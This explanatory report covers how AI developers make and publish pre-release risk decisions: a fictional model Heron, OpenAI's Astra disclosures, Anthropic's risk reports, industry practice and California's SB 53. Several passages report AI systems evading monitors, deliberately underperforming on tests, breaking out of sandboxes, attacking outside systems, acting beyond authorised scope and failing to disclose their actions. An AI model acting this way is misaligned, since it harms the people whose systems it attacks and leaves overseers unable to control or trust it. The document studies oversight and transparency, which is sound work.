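# Publishing AI development and risk decisions before deployment

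## Decisions made before an AI model is deployed, and ways of publishing them

AI developers make most of the decisions that shape a model before they deploy it, that is, before they make it available outside the company. They choose what to train and on which data, what dangers to test for, how to interpret the results, which safeguards to build, and whether their own staff may use the model in the meantime (internal deployment). These are intermediate decisions, because they come before the decision to deploy. Several developers already publish an account of some of them, mostly on the day a model comes out. Whether developers should publish more of them, and sooner, is disputed in AI governance.

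The dispute mostly concerns frontier models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) uses the term loosely for models that come close to or exceed the most capable existing ones, and that differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. Developers often fail to foresee the abilities a model gains during training, so many of the judgments about danger come after planning and before release.

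### One model, from plan to release

Heron is a fictional model from a fictional company. Its path to deployment mostly follows the written rules of two real companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework, so details may change.

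Heron begins as a plan for a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data. The company's research leaders must decide whether to start the run and how large to make it. They can't test Heron yet, but they can test earlier models and small experimental versions. Shevlane and colleagues recommend doing this, using the results to forecast what the full run will produce, and including the forecast in a training risk assessment. If the small versions are worryingly good at breaking into computers, the leaders can delay the run, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model. Heron's leaders decide this alone, but Shevlane and colleagues suggest that in a mature system an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run. The decision is documented in the risk assessment and a technical plan covering data, computing power and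 training objectives.

Once training starts, researchers save copies of the partially trained model and test them at intervals. After each round of tests, research leaders decide whether to continue, change the method or stop. They use capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two. A model at the High threshold would significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards ready before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical threshold could open an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, whatever its release plans, and its rules call for a halt to further development until it has specified those safeguards. The minimum record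 of this stage is a file of test results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out a more demanding standard, under which a developer would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

After training, Heron undergoes formal dangerous-capability tests. Automated tests come first, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that the company has set beforehand as a sign of possible danger. Suppose this threshold is 60% on a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with pathogens, and Heron scores 63%. At OpenAI, staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee considers all the evidence it has and can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it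 has not, or order a "deep dive" into slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert attempts to draw out harmful help or laboratory studies by outsiders. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. Heron's committee orders a deep dive. The biologists who carry it out disagree, and the committee decides to treat Heron as over the High threshold.

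Meanwhile the company's engineers want to use Heron for their own work, so someone has to decide which staff may use it, with which tools, and under what monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to each next stage. At Heron's company the head of safety signs the review, and the signed review, including its conditions, is the record of the decision. The record normally stays inside the company, although internal use can itself endanger outsiders. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made this argument in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

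Because Heron counts as High, the company must also decide which safeguards it needs and how well they have to work. A safety team lists the ways a user could cause severe harm with Heron, matches each with a safeguard (training the model to refuse, filters on its answers, identity checks on customers), and picks a test and a pass mark for each safeguard. Testers then attack the safeguards and find a phrasing that gets past the filter, which engineers patch. Under OpenAI's rules, a Safeguards Report sets out the routes to harm, the evidence on each safeguard, the remaining risk and the limits of the information. The committee may recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose a narrower release.

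Company leaders make the final decision to release a model. At OpenAI, the committee makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person he designates decides, and can do so without the committee's participation. The board can reverse that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment and any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body in the company's governance, must also give explicit approval when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already impose. Heron's chief executive approves the launch, and the company publishes a long document about the model the same day.

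### The documents and the decisions they record

That document is a system card (also called a model card), which describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, its reasons for the deployment decision and, for models over the High threshold, information about the safeguards, with redactions where it sees a need. A card like this covers Heron from the dangerous-capability tests onward, but it need not include the decision to start the training run at that size or the terms on which engineers began to use the model.

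A frontier safety framework comes before any particular model and is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It sets out which dangers to track, where the capability thresholds lie, who recommends and who approves. Early frameworks also set conditions for halting development and deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the first three. Readers need the framework to understand the card, because "Heron reached High in biology" means little unless they know what High requires.

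Anthropic undertakes to publish a risk report every three to six months, rather than with each model launch. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models whose risks significantly exceed those covered in earlier reports. The company must explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also review decisions made since the previous report to deploy such models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model raises risks well beyond anything it has analysed in public, it must produce a separate analysis within 30 days. The risk report is therefore the published document most likely to contain the decision that let Heron's engineers start work.

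*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Unlike a system card, which can list test results and leave readers to draw their own conclusion, a safety case has to state the conclusion, break it into claims and attach evidence to each. For Heron, the conclusion might be that releasing it will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and the claims might be that the model refuses such requests, that monitors catch users who get past the refusals, and that only trustworthy customers can switch the filters off. Someone who disproves the claim about monitors can then see how much of the argument still holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the method to decisions to develop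 a model as well as to deploy one, so a company could write a case for any of Heron's stages. Practice lags behind these proposals. OpenAI, for example, calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### Four things that "publishing a decision" can mean

The least a company can publish is the outcome, for example that its model Heron has crossed the High threshold in biology and that the company will release it with filters. Readers can then check whether the company followed the procedure in its framework, but they have to trust its finding that Heron crossed the threshold.

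If the company publishes its evidence, readers get the 63% score, the test questions or a description of them, the biologists' findings and the success rate of the attacks on the filter. Specialists can then object that the questions were too easy or the attackers too few. But the evidence doesn't explain why the company reached its conclusion when the biologists were divided. Readers also need the company's reasons, which are informative only alongside the alternatives it rejected. It may have considered offering Heron only to vetted laboratories, or waiting two months for a better filter. If readers know that the company rejected the delay for commercial reasons, they will judge the release differently than if they know only that the filter passed its test.

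The last kind of material is the record of internal debate, which includes drafts, memos, minutes, and the note in which one committee member wrote that the patched filter would not last a week. These records can reveal doubts that the official reasons leave out, but they are also what people are most likely to stop writing down if they expect outsiders to read them.

A company can publish at one of these levels without publishing at the one before. For example, it might publish its full reasons but withhold the evidence because the test questions would reveal dangerous information. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to publish the outcome, a good deal of evidence and their reasoning, subject to redaction. Neither promises to publish the options it rejected or the debate. Anthropic sends the internal feedback on a risk report to its board and the trust, and gives the unredacted report to at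 least 200 employees.

### While the decision is open, or after it has closed

The same publication can have different effects depending on its date. If the company describes Heron's filter on launch day, an outside tester who knows a way around it can embarrass the company and perhaps prompt a repair. If the company publishes the same description four weeks earlier, the tester could change the terms of the launch.

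"Before deployment" is too coarse a description, because the decisions that precede a release become final at different times. On 1 September 2026, ahead of release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That finding was already settled when the public read it, but the model had not yet been released. Anthropic's arrangements for outside review, which are compulsory only in some cases, raise the same issue. Its staff usually seek comments from trusted outsiders on a draft risk report. The formal external reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, within a week of its going to the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment in public. Anthropic says it will try to move this review ahead of the board's. For any early disclosure, it helps to ask which decisions a reader could still affect.

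Disclosure can also be proactive or on-request. In proactive disclosure, the holder of the information publishes it without being asked. In on-request disclosure, someone must ask for it, as a journalist does when using a freedom-of-information law to obtain a government file. Requests bring out documents that the holder would never have volunteered, and they take staff time only when somebody asks. But a person who has never heard of Heron cannot ask for its Capabilities Report. Freedom-of-information laws also mostly bind public bodies, so the public usually has no right to request a private developer's files, and the debate about AI companies is largely about proactive disclosure. On-request disclosure does exist inside these companies. For example, OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the committee's recommendation.

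Informing the public, which requires only an accurate account, also differs from consulting it. A company that consults invites responses, usually within a fixed comment period, and undertakes to consider them before it decides. The company still makes the decision, but it has to leave it open long enough for people to respond and give them enough of the evidence and reasoning to do so. Inviting comments on a launch that has already happened is therefore informing, because the decision has been made. METR cited both purposes when it argued that the public has a right to understand what developers are doing so that people "can give input or prepare". People can give input only while a decision is open, but they can prepare for a settled one if the company announces it early enough.

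### The case on each side

Supporters of early publication begin with the risk to the public. In METR's view, a developer that builds a powerful model in secret and announces it on release has endangered the public without its knowledge or consent. A system card published at launch cannot undo the risks already taken. Thieves can steal a trained model whether or not it is deployed, and staff may have used it for months. The people who judged the evidence also had a stake in the decision. At OpenAI, the leaders who want to launch a model appoint the members of the committee that assesses the launch, for one-year terms. A flawed test or a hopeful reading of an ambiguous result is easiest to correct before the company acts on it, and the outsiders best placed to notice can do so only if they see it in time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues,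 2024) adds that careless developers have a reason to invest more in safety when outsiders can verify safety claims. None of this obliges a company to publish everything it knows, or to publish at once. But on this view, outsiders have little reason to trust a company's later explanation of a decision if it would not defend that decision to them while it could still change it.

Opponents of early publication can accept that outsiders should check a developer's work and still deny that the general public should do the checking, or that an unfinished decision is the right thing to check. Heron's 63% was provisional, and if it had made headlines, people would have kept repeating it whatever the deep dive found. Publishing it would also have shown thieves which model was worth stealing, and even METR grants that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some protection. Describing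 the filter before it was patched would have shown people how to get around it. Committee members who expected publication would have voiced their doubts in private instead of writing them down, and the committee would have decided on a thinner record. Competitors could read all of it and publish nothing in return. Anthropic makes a related argument about pausing, that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Selective sharing could provide the scrutiny instead. In the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, details of training go only to governments, while information on risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to developers that contribute information of their own. If those readers can find the mistakes, early publication to everyone else adds the hazards and little further safety, and the public can hold the company to a finished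 account later.

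## What AI companies disclose before release

In August and September 2026, OpenAI published three posts about Astra, a model it had not yet released. It published a system card on the day it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first post. None of the posts invited public comment. They differed in how much evidence they contained and in which decisions were still open when they appeared.

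### Astra, from warning to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made the conclusion public the next day. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

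The public learned the outcome within a day but had very little evidence to judge it by. OpenAI named no test and gave no score. It wrote only that several days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, had shown strong enough performance to raise the possibility that Astra was Critical. It was more specific about its response. It was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, had begun monitoring every use in which Astra acts on its own with tools, and planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. Those testers might influence what came next, but everyone else had to wait for OpenAI to decide whether Astra was Critical and when to release it.

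OpenAI's own post did not mention a delayed release, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. Earlier that week, members of OpenAI's technical staff had told an audience at Black Hat, a security conference, that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

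The next post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), came 11 days later, on 18 August. It said that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety.

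OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense and gave no dates for it. When it wrote this, it had not yet restarted the large run, so an outside expert who thought a restart unwise could still have objected. But OpenAI gave little information on which to base an objection. It wrote that it would first do smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards, but did not state what results would be good enough. It restarted the run on 28 August and told the public four days later.

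The post attributed the slowdown to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters the day the post appeared that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The two accounts are compatible, but they give different impressions of what makes OpenAI stop a training run.

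The August post was unusually concrete about safeguards. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not previously covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier flagship. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. The post also described a rule that outsiders can hold the company to. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

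OpenAI gave no new evidence about Astra's abilities, though, and postponed much else. It promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a separate post on monitoring, and more of its findings on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). It also planned to revise the Preparedness Framework and to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but it set no dates for consulting them and did not ask for suggestions.

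After another 14 days, on 1 September, OpenAI released the first test results and announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

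OpenAI also published results for the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that these figures came from test conditions without its cyber safeguards and did not describe normal use.

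A specialist could challenge evidence like this. Twenty flaws in one piece of software is a small sample, and a refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model itself let through about one attempt in 12, leaving filters and account monitoring to catch those. But the same post contained OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for release under its framework, and its plan to make Astra available soon. By the time a specialist could dispute the finding, OpenAI had already acted on it. OpenAI also didn't date the finding, so outsiders can't tell how long it had known.

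OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the system card, included a result missing from the post of 1 September. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor overall. Even so, the earlier post had presented the same kind of monitoring as a layer of protection without mentioning this weakness.

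Anyone who hoped to affect the launch therefore had little chance to do so at any point. In early August there was plenty of time but no evidence. OpenAI published test results only two days before the launch, and released the finding about monitoring with the model. The staged launch helped a little. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow in the coming days. Most users could have read the card before they could use the model, and OpenAI could in principle have delayed the wider release if a reader had found something alarming.

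OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on internal deployment. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, and then go through a period of restricted access. The section describes this procedure in a few paragraphs but gives no dates and no scores from the blocking tests, so readers can't check OpenAI's judgment.

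OpenAI kept revising the card after release. On 9 September, six days after launch, it expanded its discussion of the limits of the alignment tests and added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The same day it removed a chart it considered confusing from the section on models that reason about how they will be graded. On 22 September it corrected health-test scores that a faulty configuration had distorted. OpenAI logged each change with its date but did not say who had noticed the problems. The corrections are to its credit, but they mean that the launch-day version was in some places less cautious or less accurate than the version available three weeks later.

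An outside assessment of Astra also became public after the launch. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.) On 1 September, OpenAI had described Astra as far more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope. The tests were different, so the institute's result doesn't refute OpenAI's, but readers had only OpenAI's reassuring description before release.

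### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI was due to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the newspaper on the record, so the story wasn't simply a leak. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have announced the decision without the article.

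Readers learned the outcome and some of the reasons. Jain told Mint that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or report its work accurately to users. It sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, or failed to disclose what it had done. According to Mint, she also said that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to trade off this persistence against preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. This comes closer to explaining the competing considerations than most of what OpenAI published about the original Astra.

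OpenAI's framework promises documents for major deployments, so a model that it decides not to deploy may have no published documentation. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but it does not identify them. OpenAI's *Safety*, a dated list of its safety posts, had no entry with GPT-6.1 Astra in the title between 7 October and 9 November, although it included a system card addendum for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

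This omission matters because the GPT-6 Astra card gives readers only scores that OpenAI found acceptable. They can't work out its release threshold from those alone. With the unacceptable scores, outsiders could have estimated the threshold and checked whether later models in the series had fixed the problem or OpenAI had relaxed the threshold. A company's staff may also still use a model after its public release is cancelled.

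OpenAI had disclosed much more about an accident a few days earlier. On 25 September it reported that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, had got past network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reported that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's 18 August post had said that staff should pause a serious case if they could not dismiss it within 30 minutes. If this alert belonged in the highest-priority class, the response was slower than that standard. Outsiders could make this comparison only because OpenAI had published the rule before the accident and the timings after it.

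### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months regardless of its launch schedule, so a report can cover a model even if its release is cancelled. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra would have to appear in the next report if the company kept using it internally and it added enough risk. However, a decision made just after one report may not be disclosed for months.

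Anthropic began producing these reports because yes-or-no thresholds had become hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) said in its public record of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to produce a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, though it maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced risk reports covering all deployed models.

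The same record contains one small piece of evidence that publication can change a company's rules without a formal comment period. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy appeared on 24 February, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic amended both on 2 April. One amendment clarified that a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress meant that the capabilities of AI systems as a whole advanced twice as fast, not that researchers became twice as productive. The other clarified that Anthropic could pause development even where the policy did not require it. Anthropic said neither change significantly altered the policy's substance. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of a report, and version 3.3, in May, revised the arrangements for updates on individual models between reports.

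Anthropic has also published plans for safeguards before building them. In October 2024 it described the filters, monitoring and security controls it intended to have ready for more dangerous models. Outside engineers could have criticised the design while it was still easy to change, though Anthropic labelled the descriptions non-binding.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the fullest example of disclosure under the current system. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that the 186-page document revealed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Mythos 5 had until then been Anthropic's most capable disclosed model. Model 2 was the stronger, and Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Anthropic considered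 it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been in April.

The public thus learned of Model 2 before deployment, but after Anthropic had made the most important decision up to then, to let employees work with it. Someone who objected could ask Anthropic to restrict that use, but it was too late to argue against starting it. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview also matters, because the 30-day deadline for a separate analysis applies only when the rise in risk is large enough. Anthropic itself judges whether it is, and that judgment affects how soon outsiders hear about a model.

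Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings, which covers harm from a model that has access to an organisation's systems and tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions. It rated the chance of this harm "very low" in February and "low" in August. It attributed the change to recent incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. An unreleased model was responsible for one of the breaches. It counts in the reports' favour that Anthropic publicly raised its own risk rating, but the labels don't make clear how much the risk has grown, so readers have to work that out from the argument.

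The company also qualified its finding on AI-driven research. It judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, the threshold it had clarified in April, but SiliconANGLE quoted it as being "less confident" in that assessment. A system card that recorded only whether a model had crossed the threshold would have omitted that uncertainty.

The August report also disclosed that a biological classifier, one of the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests about biology, had been off for nearly a year. Outsiders can judge a safeguard's design from a published description, such as the one Anthropic released in 2024, but they can't tell from it whether the safeguard is running. They depend on the company to check and to admit what it finds.

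### New disclosures, October to December 2026

OpenAI gave weeks of notice for Astra but did not do the same for its next Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. It released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the rating and the release together, and OpenAI's list of safety posts from 7 October onward has no earlier entry for the model. There was perhaps less to warn about, since the public already knew that OpenAI had one model at this level. But OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws had been unknown. If the notice for Astra was meant to help defenders prepare, they had as much reason to want notice of GPT-6 Cyber.

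The autumn disclosures included more about training. On 18 November OpenAI published an account of its safeguards from training to release, and *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarised the main points. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It had also built a system, Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. These facts help in assessing the company's ability to respond, but they describe decisions OpenAI had already carried out.

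Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that four outside organisations would work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that they would have access to some unreleased models and that public reports would follow. One of the four, METR, is to study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If METR publishes early enough, readers could get an independent account of the run before they can use the resulting model.

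At the beginning of December, Anthropic said that it had delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and that the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek trade outlet InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The statement gave little evidence of what did prompt the delay. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, so its start date is about the earliest decision a developer could disclose. Until recently, an outsider would have had no way to learn of such a delay.

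OpenAI released the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It proposes shared capability limits based partly on this measure, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds each limit. Companies would have to provide this evidence before deciding to go further, regardless of their launch schedule. But the published values come from OpenAI's internal code, and InfoCom reported that third parties can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

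### The wider industry

Critics of other companies have usually complained that documents come out after launch or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

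Companies averaged about 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of what developers disclose. The average was 58 the year before, but for a partly different set of companies. These scores are only a rough guide to disclosure before release, because the index covers training data, computing power and the effects of models in use as well as safety, and companies can earn points for documents they publish long after a launch.

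SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, reviewed 857 releases by Chinese developers and found safety results specific to the model for 3.6% of them, or about 31 releases. For 1.1%, about nine releases, the results were published by launch. A customer deciding on launch day whether to use any of the other models would have found no safety results for it. The review covers only published results, so it can't show how many developers ran tests without publishing the results. The percentages also count minor updates and flagship models equally, so disclosure would be better than they suggest if the few developers that publish also make the strongest models.

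## What the law requires AI developers to publish, and when

OpenAI chose when to tell the public about Astra, but the law now requires some of what it published on launch day. California and the European Union already require developers to document the risks of their most capable models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws tie the timing of the main report on a new model to the model's release, and none gives the public a comment period first.

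### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or has started training one intended to exceed that figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

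A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. In it, the company must explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also explain how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

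The law leaves the substance of the disclosures to each company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed, called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A company could comply with a high or low threshold, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it.

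A large developer can also change the threshold. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. On the plain wording, the 30 days run from the change, so a company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March.

The transparency report covers a particular model and is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Every frontier developer must publish one, whatever its revenue. The basic version is short and gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way for people to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. Developers can meet the requirement by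 including all the required information in a system card.

Large developers must report risk from internal use separately, by sending California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The office may show the summaries only to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. If Heron's company were in California, it would have to send the office a summary of its assessment of the risk of letting engineers use Heron, and a journalist could not obtain that summary through a public records request. Legislators had considered making such assessments public, but according to the committee's analysis, late amendments made them confidential, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10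 million to $1 million. The legislature said the assessments should be confidential because they might contain information that could threaten public safety.

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

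Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. It applies to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, break their own framework, or make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. There is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

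### Why "concurrently" leaves no time to respond

Suppose Heron's company opens access to customers on a Tuesday and posts the system card at the same time, which meets the deadline. A biologist reads the card and realises by Thursday that the test questions were far too easy. She can write to the company, since the law guarantees her a contact address, but customers have already had Heron for two days. The company doesn't have to answer her or reconsider the release.

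She might still persuade it to add a filter or withdraw the model, but she can't affect the original decision. For that, the law would need a gap between publication and release, and a duty to consider what people submitted in the gap. SB 53 has neither. It encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum and leaves the timing to them. By publishing test results two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI gave more notice than California requires. (Whether release is the right trigger in the first place is the subject of the next section.)

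The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Outside testers can therefore study a model for months before any report is due. A launch to a few vetted customers appears to count as deployment, so in a staged release the report would be due at the first stage, and later customers could read it before they get access.

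The deadline addresses the older complaint about late or missing cards. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used enough computing power to qualify, delays like theirs would now break California law. OpenAI's reason for giving GPT-4.1 no card, that it was not a frontier model, could also be checked objectively, because the law defines frontier models by computing power and not by the company's opinion. But a developer owes no transparency report on a model that never reaches customers. OpenAI will not have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the GPT-6 Astra it launched in September, if it never releases the model.

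### An alleged breach, and a lawsuit on other grounds

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model with High cybersecurity capability could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

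The dispute depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks or promise less in them, because it makes each company's own framework enforceable.

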